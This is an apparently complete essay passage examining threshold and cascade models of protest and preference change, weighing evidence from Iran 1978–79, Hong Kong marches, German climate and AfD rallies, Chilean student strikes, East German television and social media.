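Even a tiny shift in thresholds can change the outcome. In Granovetter's example of a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve, with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the riot settled at about 4% of the crowd. If news lowers everyone's threshold by one percentage point, the riot no longer settles at a low level but spreads to the whole crowd. Lazzaro and colleagues could measure thresholds only in steps of 25 points. Not every distribution is so sensitive, but we could not tell from a survey that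 coarse whether this one was.

A researcher can repeat a survey after an important event, but that doesn't help if thresholds change during the cascade, when there may be no time to ask again. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues that thresholds changed during the cascade in Iran in 1978 and 1979.

### Iran, 1978–79

Kurzman, a sociologist who interviewed Iranians about the revolution, describes the experience as confusion. He distinguishes confusion, in which people sense that the rules have changed and no longer know what to expect, from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing who will win a match. In October 1978, less than four months before the monarchy fell, the liberal opposition leader Mehdi Bazargan met Ayatollah Khomeini outside Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of elections. Khomeini's own delegates in Tehran kept no minutes of their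 meetings, in case the state proved stronger than it looked. In November the Shah's security police reported that everyone was asking everyone else what was going to happen.

Kurzman imagines a researcher trying to forecast the Iranian Revolution with a survey that asks three questions: whether people support a protest, whether they would join if it reached a certain size, and whether they expect it to get that big. He argues that the protest itself can drastically change the answers to all three. In 1977, only "heroes, fools, and provocateurs" would have told a surveyor that they would join a revolution once it passed a certain size. Most people would have refused to answer for fear of the security forces.

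Kuran's model predicts that people will fear surveyors. Kurzman also claims that people came to want things they hadn't wanted before. Two weeks after seeing a demonstration of millions, a leftist woman said that Islam was a great religion "because it makes all things possible". Days before the monarchy fell, a man in Tehran told a newspaper that his wife had become an Islamist activist, when a year earlier her biggest problem had been the clothes she was having sent from London.

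Much of this evidence doesn't count against fixed thresholds. Rumours, conflicting predictions and constant questioning are signs that people's expectations were changing, which Kuran's model allows. The participants' confusion is also unsurprising if thresholds matter. In Granovetter's square, each person knows at most their own threshold, so nobody can foresee the riot even though its outcome is already certain. Kurzman asks what outside observers could have known that Iranians did not, apart from the outcome, and one answer is the distribution of thresholds.

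Bazargan's case is ambiguous too. Kurzman cites him as someone whose preferences changed, because he favoured a constitutional monarchy in September and sided with Khomeini in October. But he may have wanted the same things throughout and concluded that a cautious approach could no longer achieve them.

The leftist woman is a better example, because by her own account the size of the crowd changed what she thought of the cause. Both she and the husband spoke before the revolution had won, so they weren't just adjusting their stories to please a new government, although they may have felt pressure from people around them. A few such accounts show that the cascade can change people's preferences, but not how many people it changed or whether the revolution would have happened without those people.

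Kurzman's most serious challenge to the strategy method is that asking Iranians what they would do if the whole country rose up would have been meaningless before that seemed to be happening. Although he studies revolutions, he can't answer the question for his own country. He could, however, list causes for which he would march in Washington and say how many other marchers would make it worthwhile, because he knows what a march is like and doesn't expect to be shot at. So advance answers are more trustworthy for familiar, low-risk actions than for the upheavals that threshold models are famous for explaining. Even for familiar actions, Kurzman notes, psychologists have repeatedly found that people aren't especially good at predicting their own behavior.

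### When a moving threshold still explains something

Defenders of the models can reply that a threshold depends on factors such as the downsides of acting, the issue and recent events, so the model still holds if the threshold shifts when these change.

This reply can even cover some changes that the cascade causes. Suppose that each extra percentage point of participation lowers a woman's threshold by half a point, because bigger crowds make her like the cause more. If her threshold is 30% when nobody is protesting, it is 25% when 10% are and 20% when 20% are. She joins at 20%, where the two numbers meet. More generally, if her initial threshold is t and each point of participation lowers it by c points, she joins when participation r satisfies

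r ≥ t − cr, or equivalently r ≥ t/(1 + c).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on r, so she behaves exactly like someone with a fixed threshold of 20%, and the mathematics of the cascade stays the same. But if researchers ask her threshold beforehand and she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she will say 30%. A survey of people like her would make the society look more stable than it is.

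This rescue works only if thresholds change with participation in a consistent way. It fails if 20% participation persuades her to join when the crowd has marched peacefully but frightens her off when the crowd has burned a cinema, because no single number can then describe when she will join.

The general reply is testable when researchers say in advance what moves thresholds and by how much. Lazzaro and colleagues do this for lotteries. Among people willing to adopt, moving from an unattractive urn to an attractive one lowers the threshold by 1.43 peers on average, and hiding half the balls raises it by 1.05. Repeating the experiment could show that these estimates are wrong. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, made preferences shift gradually, and their threshold model still predicted the outcome in 96%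 of their experimental societies.

The reply explains nothing when the only evidence that thresholds changed is the behaviour the change is supposed to explain. Suppose that 5% of a city protests on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday. We can say that thresholds fell on Monday night, so that 30% of people now had thresholds of 5% or lower, and rose again on Tuesday night, so that only 10% had thresholds of 30% or lower. We could explain any three numbers this way. If the distribution F can change freely every day, the rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)) fits every possible history and so predicts nothing.

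The affirmative action study falls between these extremes. Janas and colleagues measured thresholds directly instead of inferring a shift from people's later behaviour, so the shift is a real finding. They take it as evidence that thresholds contain information that standard measures miss. But if neither perceived benefits nor beliefs changed, something else moved the thresholds. Until someone identifies it, nobody can predict how the next policy change will affect thresholds.

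No one has either kind of measurement for Iran. A defender of threshold models can say that the great marches of 1978 lowered people's thresholds, and may well be right. To test this on a future movement, researchers would have to ask people about their thresholds before and after a large march, estimate the march's effect, and use that estimate to predict turnout at marches they hadn't yet observed.

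## Whether larger numbers draw people in or let them stay home

Threshold models require strategic complements, where larger numbers draw people in. The theory of free riding, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965, predicts the opposite, called strategic substitutes. If a student protest wins lower tuition fees, every student pays less, including those who didn't take part. A student who expects a huge turnout may therefore stay home.

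One objection to the free-riding argument is that a single protester makes almost no difference to the outcome, as Kuran's model assumes. Free riding would then explain why few people protest to influence the outcome, but not why their decisions should depend on how many others protest. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, point out that activists may believe their presence matters even if it doesn't. If enough of them believe this, larger numbers can lead people to stay home.

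### Cascades with free riders in them

Suppose everyone in a group has a ceiling instead of a threshold, and stays at home if they expect turnout to be above it. If the ceilings are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an expected turnout of 70% brings out only 30% of people. Only an expectation of 50% comes true. This group has no tipping point, and a rumour of a large turnout makes the turnout smaller.

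Crowds that mix the two kinds of people are harder to predict. In the bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 13, the riot grew slowly and then took in everyone. Suppose that a fifth of the people at every threshold also have a ceiling, and go home when the riot gets too big for them. If their ceiling is 50%, the riot still grows and settles at 80%. If their ceiling is 5%, it stays at around 5% or 6%.

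Free riders can even start a cascade. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot settled at about 4% of the crowd. If we replace a fifth of that crowd with free riders who think somebody has to act, and who do so whenever fewer than half of the crowd is acting, they and the few instigators make up 21% of the crowd. That is enough to bring the total to just over 50% in the next round. The free riders then go home, but the riot continues without them and settles at 80%. To predict the outcome, we would need to know how many free riders there are and how large the riot must be before they go home.

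Complements don't guarantee a cascade either. If ten new protesters attract five more, who attract two or three more, the total soon levels off at about twenty. For a cascade to accelerate, each new participant has to attract more than one other, at least at some levels of turnout. An experiment therefore has to measure the strength of the response as well as its direction.

### A march in Hong Kong

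Opponents of Chinese Communist Party rule in Hong Kong used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the 2016 march to test how students respond to expected turnout.

A week before the march, researchers asked undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to take part. The students also guessed what percentage of the other students in the study planned to march, and what percentage actually would. Each guess within two percentage points of the truth earned a HK$10 bonus. About 17% said they would march or probably would.

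The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two-thirds of the students what they had guessed about the others' plans, and told them the true figure was 17%. All the students then guessed again how many would actually march. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked the students whether they had gone. The three surveys were completed by 1,234 students.

The same news should have opposite effects on different people. A student who had guessed 5% learns that the march is more popular than she thought, while one who had guessed 40% learns that it is less popular. These effects could have cancelled out in an average over all students, so Cantoni and colleagues analysed those with low and high guesses separately. The numbers of marchers below follow from their published percentages.

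| First guess about others' plans | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched without the news | Marched after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march after learning that the march was more popular than they had thought, and 6.4 points more likely after learning that it was less popular. Across both groups, each extra point of expected turnout among fellow students lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points. The researchers warn against taking that figure too literally, because the information also changed how many people students expected to march from the rest of Hong Kong.

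The result is based on 37 marchers. In the group with low guesses, the effect on turnout is significant only at the 10% level. In the group with high guesses, just one student who wasn't given the news marched. If five had, the estimated effect would have fallen by more than half. But the results in both groups support the same conclusion, and the effect was largest among students whose guesses were furthest from the truth.

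The most obvious sources of bias would also have pushed the result in the other direction. Students who heard that a march was popular might have inferred that the cause was good or that the researchers wanted them to go, and either belief would raise turnout. Students might have lied about whether they had marched, but a list experiment suggested they were willing to admit to peaceful opposition.

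### Why a bigger march might put people off

Cantoni and colleagues propose three explanations and describe their evidence for them as only suggestive. The first is free riding. Students may want the march to be big enough to impress the government, but see less need to go if they expect it to be big enough without them. More altruistic students were more likely to march, as we would expect if they saw marching as a contribution to a common good.

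The second explanation is fear of a crackdown. Granovetter's rioters are safer in a bigger crowd, but the students thought a crackdown was more likely if the march was large. Suppose the police would arrest 100 people in a crackdown, and the chance of a crackdown is 10% at a march of 10,000 and 80% at a march of 50,000. Each marcher's risk of arrest rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, even though the 100 arrests would be spread over more people.

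Third, people may march to show their friends how committed they are, and joining a small march is better evidence of commitment. Among students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends who were more strongly antiauthoritarian than other marchers' friends. The same motive can also make people more likely to join when turnout is higher. When nearly everyone takes part, staying away attracts attention, and people may join to avoid the stigma.

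These explanations also suggest where the result might not apply. Hong Kong's marches belonged to a long campaign, and the government tolerated small protests. Where every protest is illegal and a crackdown is certain, only the number of people sharing the risk matters, and in the example above the risk would fall from 1% to 0.2%. People also have less reason to turn out just to keep a movement alive when a single uprising will either topple the regime or be crushed. The researchers therefore expect larger numbers to draw people in more often in uprisings like the Arab Spring. They add that this might have happened even in the 2016 march at a different level of turnout.

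The experiment refutes the assumption, used in many economic models of protest, that larger numbers always make people more likely to join, but it doesn't refute Kuran's account of Iran or Eastern Europe. A forecaster who wants to use a threshold model now needs some evidence that the assumption holds in the case at hand.

### A climate strike and two far-right rallies

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, adapted the Hong Kong design for the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, and told a random two-thirds of them what share of respondents in their city planned to attend or were leaning towards it (about a third in each city). About 11% of the sample later said they had taken part in their local protest. Each extra percentage point of expected participation lowered a person's own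 chance of attending by 0.67 points on average.

In the raw data, by contrast, people who expected more others to attend were slightly more likely to attend themselves. Perhaps those who care most about the climate are more likely both to march and to assume that others will. Without the randomly assigned information, the researchers might have concluded that expecting a larger crowd makes climate protesters more likely to attend.

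An effect of this size would make turnout partly self-limiting. Suppose good weather would bring an extra 10% of people onto the streets if nobody changed their expectations. If everyone foresees the larger crowd and responds as the estimate implies, the increase shrinks to about 6 percentage points. The response can't stay this strong over a wide range, though, since only about 11% of people attended.

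In Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023), Perino suggests that some people free ride, staying at home because they think the protest will get attention without them, while others dislike large crowds or overfull trains. The experiment can't separate these reasons. Perino's advice that organisers shouldn't exaggerate expected turnout follows fairly directly from the results. The university also concludes that many small local protests attract more people than one big one, but this is more speculative because the experiment didn't vary the number of protests or how far people had to travel.

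Hager and colleagues found both positive and negative effects of higher expected turnout in the same cities. They studied two rallies by Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party, and the left-wing counterprotests against them, in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt a year later. They recruited 567 potential protesters on the right and 897 on the left through Facebook advertisements. Each participant saw a randomly chosen turnout forecast for each side, either 5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin and either 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt. All the forecasts came from people familiar with the organisers, so showing them to participants involved no deception.

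When participants saw the higher forecast for their own side, intention to attend fell by 0.15 standard deviations among right-wing participants and rose by 0.17 among left-wing participants. When the researchers simplified the answers to yes or no, the higher forecast made right-wing participants about 6 percentage points less likely to plan to attend and left-wing participants about 6 points more likely. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

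These results are mostly about intentions. To measure behaviour, the researchers invited participants to send a photo of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In Berlin, the effect on photos is in the same direction as the effect on intentions, but it is significant only on the left, and only at the 10% level. The evidence for complements on the left is therefore weaker than the evidence for substitutes in Hong Kong, where the outcome was attendance, though students reported it themselves.

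Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. People on the left knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to see protests as fun, which is plausible because Berlin's nightclubs had organised one of the protests. The left also had more public approval. In a representative survey, 54% of Germans said they would scorn the AfD protesters in Berlin, and only 24% said this of the counterprotesters. A bigger protest gets more attention, and whether protesters welcome that depends on whether the public approves of them. The researchers hadn't specified these explanations in advance, and a comparison of two movements in two cities can't show which one matters.

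The result for the AfD fits poorly with Kuran's model, which assumes that people are more comfortable taking an unpopular position when more others take it. The people who faced more public disapproval were the ones deterred by a bigger turnout on their own side. One possible reply is that the AfD supporters in the study weren't hiding their views. Another is that the forecasts may barely have changed how much support they expected in the whole society, which is what Kuran's model concerns. A rally of 10,000 instead of 5,000 is weak evidence of how many of their neighbours agree with them.

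### Friends and strangers

The clearest behavioural evidence that larger numbers draw people in comes from Chile, where hundreds of thousands of high-school students skipped school during the 2011 protests. The working paper *Collective Action in Networks* (González, 2018) reported that students skipped school on a protest day only when more than 40% of their network did too. The published version (González, 2020) drops that figure and finds that a student's network had a positive influence only once more than half of its members were absent, with the strongest influence at around 60–70%.

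González studied about 500,000 students on 16 June 2011, the first massive protest day. He defined a student's network as everyone who had shared a class with them since 2007, about 80 people on average. Like the doctors who prescribed tetracycline, classmates might behave alike without influencing one another, so he needed a cause of classmates' absence that affected a student only through those classmates.

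Suppose Inés has a former classmate, Tomás. Tomás also knows Rosa, who attends a different school from Inés and has never been in a class with her. If Rosa skipped school on 12 May, the first national protest day, Tomás became more likely to skip on 16 June. If Rosa's absence can affect Inés only through Tomás, researchers can use it to separate his influence on Inés from her influence on him and from events at her school. This assumption would fail if Rosa and Inés shared something relevant that the data missed, such as a neighbourhood where the protests were popular. Reassuringly, absences among students like Rosa before the protests began did not predict absences among students like Tomás on 16 June.

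In an ordinary regression, a 10-point rise in absences in a student's network went with a 4.9-point rise in the student's own chance of being absent. Using only the variation that came from students like Rosa, the effect was 0.9 points. Averaged over the whole range, an effect that small is far too weak for one absence to cause more than one other, although the average could hide a steeper response near the 60–70% mark.

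González considers the results consistent with Granovetter's model, and the sharp increase in influence above 50% resembles a threshold effect. But if classmates have no effect until half of them are absent, students' networks can't explain how the protests started. Something else has to bring a network to 50%, and only about 20% of students in the sample were absent on 16 June.

Absence is also an imperfect measure of protest. González estimates that about 22% of the students who skipped school in Santiago that day attended the main rally. The others may have protested elsewhere or stayed at home. Students with good attendance records responded more to their networks than students with poor records, so they probably weren't just using the protests as an excuse for a day off.

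A second Hong Kong experiment may explain why the results from Chile and the 2016 march differed. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend the 2017 march, and varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. The incentive raised turnout by 10 percentage points in 2017. A year later, with no incentive, those students were still 5 percentage points more likely to march. This lasting effect appeared mainly in groups where at least half the students had received the incentive. The students' political beliefs had barely changed, but those in the groups with the most incentives had made more new political friends.

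Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that friends and strangers matter for different reasons. Friends make a march more enjoyable, help one another get there and notice who stayed away. Turnout among strangers mainly affects whether the march will succeed and whether the police will intervene. This distinction fits most of the evidence. News about strangers' turnout discouraged people in Hong Kong, at the climate strike and among AfD supporters, while absent classmates encouraged students in Chile to skip school. The left-wing counterprotesters were the exception. They responded positively to a forecast about strangers, but they were also the group with more friends who protested.

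None of these experiments varied friends' and strangers' attendance separately at the same protest, and the Chilean students differed from the other participants in age, country and what they risked. If the distinction between friends and strangers is right, a protest could spread through one circle of friends after another, then slow down as everyone else hears that the crowd is already large. A model with a single threshold for each person can't represent this, because ten friends and ten strangers would push the person in opposite directions.

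### Attending a protest and voicing an opinion

Most of the reasons to expect substitutes depend on what protesting involves. A march takes up an afternoon, the streets may be crowded, and the police may intervene. Telling a colleague that you worry about AI takes a few seconds, and the main risk is that the colleague will think less of you. People also have less reason to free ride when it comes to speech. In Kuran's model, people speak honestly partly because pretending is unpleasant, and someone else's honesty doesn't make your own pretending any less unpleasant. The case for complements is therefore stronger for speech than for marches.

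The case isn't conclusive. Someone who enjoys being the first to hold an opinion may lose interest once it becomes common, like the students who preferred a small march. Some ways of voicing concern, such as writing a long letter to a legislator, take enough effort that people again have a reason to free ride. Lazzaro and colleagues found that people choosing lotteries rarely switched from yes to no as more of their peers said yes, but a person can't free ride on someone else's lottery ticket, and choosing one doesn't put friendships at risk.

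Recent studies of climate protests measured opinions instead of attendance. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) compared 24,535 survey responses from the days before and after protests. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher on average after a protest, and the increase was largest where concern had been low. This fits complements, where larger numbers draw more people in, but a protest also brings speeches and news coverage, so the increase may have had little to do with the size of the crowd.

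*The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) isolated turnout more directly. Its two experiments, run during a German national election, tested how learning about the turnout at major climate demonstrations affected people interested in politics. High turnout made them think the movement was more effective, but it didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote. Both free riding and a preference cascade would require this belief in the movement's effectiveness, since people can rely on a movement only if they think it will succeed without them, and people hiding their views need to believe that the side they privately favor is strong. Participants gave their answers privately, so the experiments can't show which of the two would happen in public.

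## Whether people can see how many others have acted

Researchers told the students in Hong Kong how popular the march was. People in Granovetter's and Kuran's models need similar information, because they all respond to the same total number of people acting, whether they see it or only expect it. In real life, people have to guess that number from their friends' actions, the news and rumours. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that a person's threshold more plausibly depends on their own contacts than on distant strangers.

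### The same people with a narrower view

Suppose four colleagues are unhappy with their manager. Dana will complain whatever the others do. Eli will complain once one other person has, Fay once two have, and Gus once three have. In a meeting where everyone can hear each other, Dana complains first, followed by Eli, Fay and then Gus.

Now suppose they all work from home. Dana talks only to Fay, Fay also talks to Gus, and Gus also talks to Eli. Dana complains, and Fay hears about it but needs a second complaint before joining in. Eli needs to hear only one complaint but hears none. Three of the four stay silent, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

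Local visibility can also start a cascade that global visibility would prevent. Suppose 100 people stand in a line. One is an instigator, and each of the others will join once half the people they can see have joined. If everyone can see the whole line, the instigator is only about 1% of the people they see, and nobody follows. If people can see only those right next to them, each of the instigator's neighbours sees that at least half have joined, so they join too, and the behaviour spreads to both ends of the line.

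When people can't see the total number who have acted, cascades become harder to predict, though not necessarily rarer. This is because a forecaster who knows every threshold also needs to know who can see whom.

### Too few contacts, or too many

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts modelled people who respond only to their own contacts. Each person joins once a certain share of their contacts have joined. Watts linked people at random, started with one person who had joined, and asked when the behaviour would spread through a large part of the network.

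Early on, hardly anyone has more than one contact who has joined, so the behaviour can spread only through people whom a single contact can tip. Someone with a threshold of 18% and five contacts needs only one of them to join, since one in five is 20%. With six contacts they need two, since one in six is 17%. A large cascade can happen only if the easily tipped people are linked to one another in a cluster that runs through the whole network.

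Let p(k) be the share of people who have k contacts, v(k) the chance that a single contact can tip such a person, and z the average number of contacts. A large cascade is possible when

Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) > z.

Dividing the left-hand side by z gives the average number of people each newly tipped person tips, which has to be more than one. The left-hand side includes the factor k because people with many contacts are more likely to be among any given person's contacts, and the factor k − 1 because nobody can pass the behaviour back to the person they got it from.

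Suppose everyone acts once 18% of their contacts have acted. If people average 0.8 contacts, each person who acts prompts about 0.8 others to act, and the cascade dies out because people have too few contacts. With an average of three contacts, that number rises to 1.9, and the cascade can spread widely. With eight, it falls to 0.3, because most people have too many inactive contacts for one active contact to sway them. Large cascades are possible only if the average is between about 1 and 5.8 contacts.

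The upper limit matters most to forecasters. Near it, almost every initial action fails to spread, but the rare one that does spread reaches nearly everyone. Watts ran 1,000 trials at this limit, and only one produced a large cascade, which reached the entire network. The person who started it was no different from those who started the failures. A long record of failed protests is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail.

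Watts also found that large cascades were more likely when people's thresholds varied more, but less likely when their number of contacts varied more. People with low thresholds can still have many contacts to influence, whereas people who adopt a behaviour easily only because they have few contacts can't pass it on to many others.

These limits apply when the cascade starts very small. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulated cascades well inside the region where Watts's theory rules them out. *Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* (2021) finds that a larger starting group, up to 1% of the population in its examples, makes cascades possible under a wider range of conditions. A scandal that provokes many people at once could therefore start a cascade even where a single protester could not.

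The upper limit also depends on thresholds being shares of a person's contacts. Watts thinks this is natural for decisions, because each signal matters less to someone who receives many. But if people wait for a fixed number of contacts to act, extra contacts can only help a cascade. Lazzaro and colleagues' lottery experiment couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of threshold. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a more connected society is more or less prone to cascades.

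### Knowing that others are willing

People in Watts's model watch what their contacts do. In the model from Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), each person knows their contacts' thresholds and which of those contacts know one another, and revolts only if certain that enough others will. The threshold includes the person themselves, so someone with a threshold of three needs two others to join.

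Suppose Wen, Xavi, Yara and Zoe each have a threshold of three, meaning they will revolt only if at least three people do, themselves included. They sit around a square table, and each knows the thresholds of the two people beside them but not of the person opposite. Wen sits between Xavi and Zoe, so she knows that the three of them would be enough. But Xavi doesn't know Zoe's threshold, and for all Wen knows, Yara would never revolt. Xavi would then know of only one other willing person and would stay at home. Wen therefore can't count on Xavi, and since all four are in the same position, nobody revolts.

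If Wen, Xavi and Yara instead all know one another, and Zoe knows only Yara, the three friends revolt and Zoe stays at home. The thresholds and the number of links are the same as before, but the three friends now have common knowledge: each knows that the others are willing, knows that they know it, and so on.

Granovetter's rule would leave both groups at home because nobody is prepared to go first. In Chwe's model, people don't need an instigator if they can count on one another, so collective action is less fragile than it appears in Granovetter's model. Suppose there are 30 people, two with each threshold from 1 to 15. If the two instigators' thresholds rise from 1 to 2, Granovetter's model predicts that nobody will act. But any two people with a threshold of 2 who know this about each other can start together. Chwe concludes that Granovetter's model is extremely sensitive to the first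 few thresholds largely because it assumes that information flows only one way.

Whether close friends or scattered acquaintances are more useful depends on how many people are needed. Chwe simulated people at random points on a square and varied how often their contacts came from their three nearest neighbours instead of from the whole population. Near neighbours were often linked to each other, as close friends are. People also learned over time about their contacts' contacts. Strong ties, those between near neighbours, worked better when thresholds were low, because a small circle of friends quickly finds out that all its members are willing, while weak ties worked better when thresholds were high, because news of willingness has to reach many people.

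In another simulation, people who each had two randomly chosen contacts often revolted late despite low thresholds, because they were slow to learn that others were willing to revolt. Network position is thus another reason not to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they joined.

A weakness of Chwe's account is that it requires people to tell their contacts honestly what they would do. In Kuran's model people may be hiding this, so Chwe's account is most convincing for friends who trust one another. Such friends may also be a poor guide to what everyone else would do. Barbera and Jackson's *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (2019) shows that talking to contacts can help or hinder an uprising, depending partly on what people believed beforehand and how many contacts they have. Someone who mostly meets like-minded people also learns less from finding that they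 agree.

### What the early followers see

Lustick and Miodownik (2019), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, use the term "zone of knowledge" for how much of the population's behaviour a person knows about. They point out that Kuran's argument depends on this, but he doesn't examine it. They turned his theory into a computer simulation and varied how much people with stronger and weaker anti-government feelings knew about everyone else.

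With some refinements to the theory, the simulation produced rare but sweeping cascades, as Kuran had argued it should. Whether a cascade happened, and how far it went, depended considerably more on how short-sighted the early followers were than on how influential the first movers were.

Kuran's ten-person example suggests why. Open opposition there stayed at 10% because the next two people needed to see 20% before joining. Suppose one of those two sees only five people, including the instigator. To her the opposition looks like 20%, so she joins. The true figure is now 20%, which is enough to bring in the other person with that threshold and eventually everyone except the one with a threshold of 100. If her five people hadn't included the instigator, she would have seen no opposition. Someone with a threshold of 80 who saw the same five people as she did, instigator included, would not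 have joined at this stage.

The simulation gives us a reason to find out what potential early followers can see, but we can't use it to learn what real people see. For that we need cases where some people had much better information about protests than others.

### East Germany with and without Western television

In East Germany in 1989, the state media first ignored the protests and then blamed them on a few thugs, while West German television reported them. West German broadcasts reached most of the country, but distance and terrain largely cut off parts of the north-east and the Dresden district. If people joined because they learned how many others were protesting, protest should have spread faster where they could watch West German television.

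Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties without West German television to similar counties with it. He found no evidence that television affected how fast or how deeply protest spread. In a survey of East German college students, those exposed to West German television were also no more likely to have protested.

In *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest* (2015), Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern tested the same idea with more detailed data and found that television had no effect on the probability of protest. As they explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), they estimated signal strength from the terrain and transmitter positions, then compared it with 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, adjusting for more than 20 differences between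 counties. The events came largely from police and secret-police records, so the count didn't depend on which protests journalists covered.

The result held in separate analyses that covered only each county's first protest, allowed for protests spreading between counties, or let the effect of television change over time. The last check matters because reliable news was presumably scarcer before the Berlin Wall fell.

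The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) notes that Kern's findings bear on both Lohmann's and Kuran's accounts, since both give information an important role in bringing people out to protest. It adds that the matched counties may have differed in some unmeasured way.

West German television might also have left viewers better informed about the protests but less eager to join them. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that it made East Germans more satisfied with life and more supportive of the regime. If the two effects cancelled out, comparing counties would show no difference even though the information mattered.

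News could also have travelled by word of mouth to counties without reception. If a report reached Leipzig by television and Dresden by telephone, it would have raised protest in both cities, and comparing them would not reveal its effect.

Studies that follow events over time do find a connection between media coverage and protest. *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* (Grdešić 2014) found that West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest during the first phase of the revolution. *Repression Will Be Televised* (Paula) found that West German reports of repression encouraged protest across the country but discouraged it in communities near where the repression had happened. Repression that television didn't cover had no effect on the spread of protest.

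These findings are compatible with no difference between counties if the news reached people who hadn't watched it. But coverage and protest can rise together because both respond to the same events, such as a government concession. Paula's results also concern news of danger rather than news of how many people are marching.

The map of television reception is at least detailed enough to reveal some effects. *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Kvasnicka 2026) found that counties without Western television had higher rates of murder and arson against foreigners in the early 1990s. But years of viewing could have shaped attitudes to foreigners, while reports of protests had only weeks to have an effect.

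The East German studies are strong evidence against the idea that people had to see the protests on television before joining. They also undermine the use of 1989 as a standard example of broadcast news setting off a cascade. They don't refute threshold models, because a resident of Dresden could see the size of the local crowd without a television, and that may have mattered more than a national total. The results also don't show that people would have ignored a reliable national figure, because a news report of a demonstration doesn't show how many viewers privately sympathise with it.

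### News from people one knows

A study of radio found a similar result for an earlier East German revolt, the uprising of 17 June 1953. It spread across the country very quickly, and historians gave much of the credit to RIAS, an American-run radio station in Berlin. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared towns whose signal strength differed for reasons that probably had nothing to do with politics. They found no evidence that the broadcasts had spread the protests. Their results suggest that social ties played an important part instead.

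A study of East German pastors provides more direct evidence about social ties in 1989. According to the Berlin School of Economics, pastors' connections to colleagues in other East German cities raised the chance of protest by more than 60%, although from a low level because protests were still rare. The effect was larger for cities with ties to Leipzig, where the first big protest took place.

Pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious cities, so the researchers looked separately at ties formed during first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They also looked at pastors who had worked or studied in the same place but missed each other by a few years, and found no comparable effect, so the personal tie seems to have mattered. But a pastor could tell a friend how many people had marched in Leipzig, how to organise a march, or that marching was worth the risk, and the study doesn't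 show which of these made the difference.

Visits from the West were also associated with more protest, probably for a different reason. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with simpler procedures for districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this border area with districts just outside it. Those inside received 13.5% more visitors and had about 25% more protest days in 1989. The two groups had protested similarly during the 1953 uprising, and all the districts compared could receive West German television, so neither earlier differences in protest nor access to television explains the gap.

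Stegmann argues that the visits changed what people believed and valued. Around the time of the transition, people in districts that were easier to visit attached less importance to being dutiful, a virtue the regime had promoted, and were less satisfied with democracy as it existed in East Germany. These differences were largest in the age groups most likely to have social ties to the visitors. If Stegmann is right, conversations with visitors made more people want change, which could have lowered their thresholds even if they learned nothing about how many others were protesting.

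### Social media and turnout

Social media seem to have the effect on protest that television lacked in East Germany. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian protests of 2011 and the social network VK. Many of VK's first users were fellow students of its founder, so it caught on earlier in the cities those students came from. The economists compared these cities with the home cities of people who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. They estimate that a 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%.

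This is good evidence that the network increased turnout, but not that people came because they knew how many others were coming. A page announcing a protest gives the time and place, lets people arrange to travel together, and may also show how many have said they will attend. *In Autocracies, a Little Media Freedom Can Go a Long Way*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes a similar point about independent media, which can show people what others believe and how likely dissent is to attract support, but can also make it easier to plan action together.

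The Russian study suggests that VK increased protest by making coordination easier rather than by spreading criticism of the government. But "coordination" can mean both arranging logistics and learning that others will turn up. Protests were less common in cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook, which fits both meanings, because a divided network makes it harder to tell everyone where to meet and harder for each user to see how many others are likely to come.

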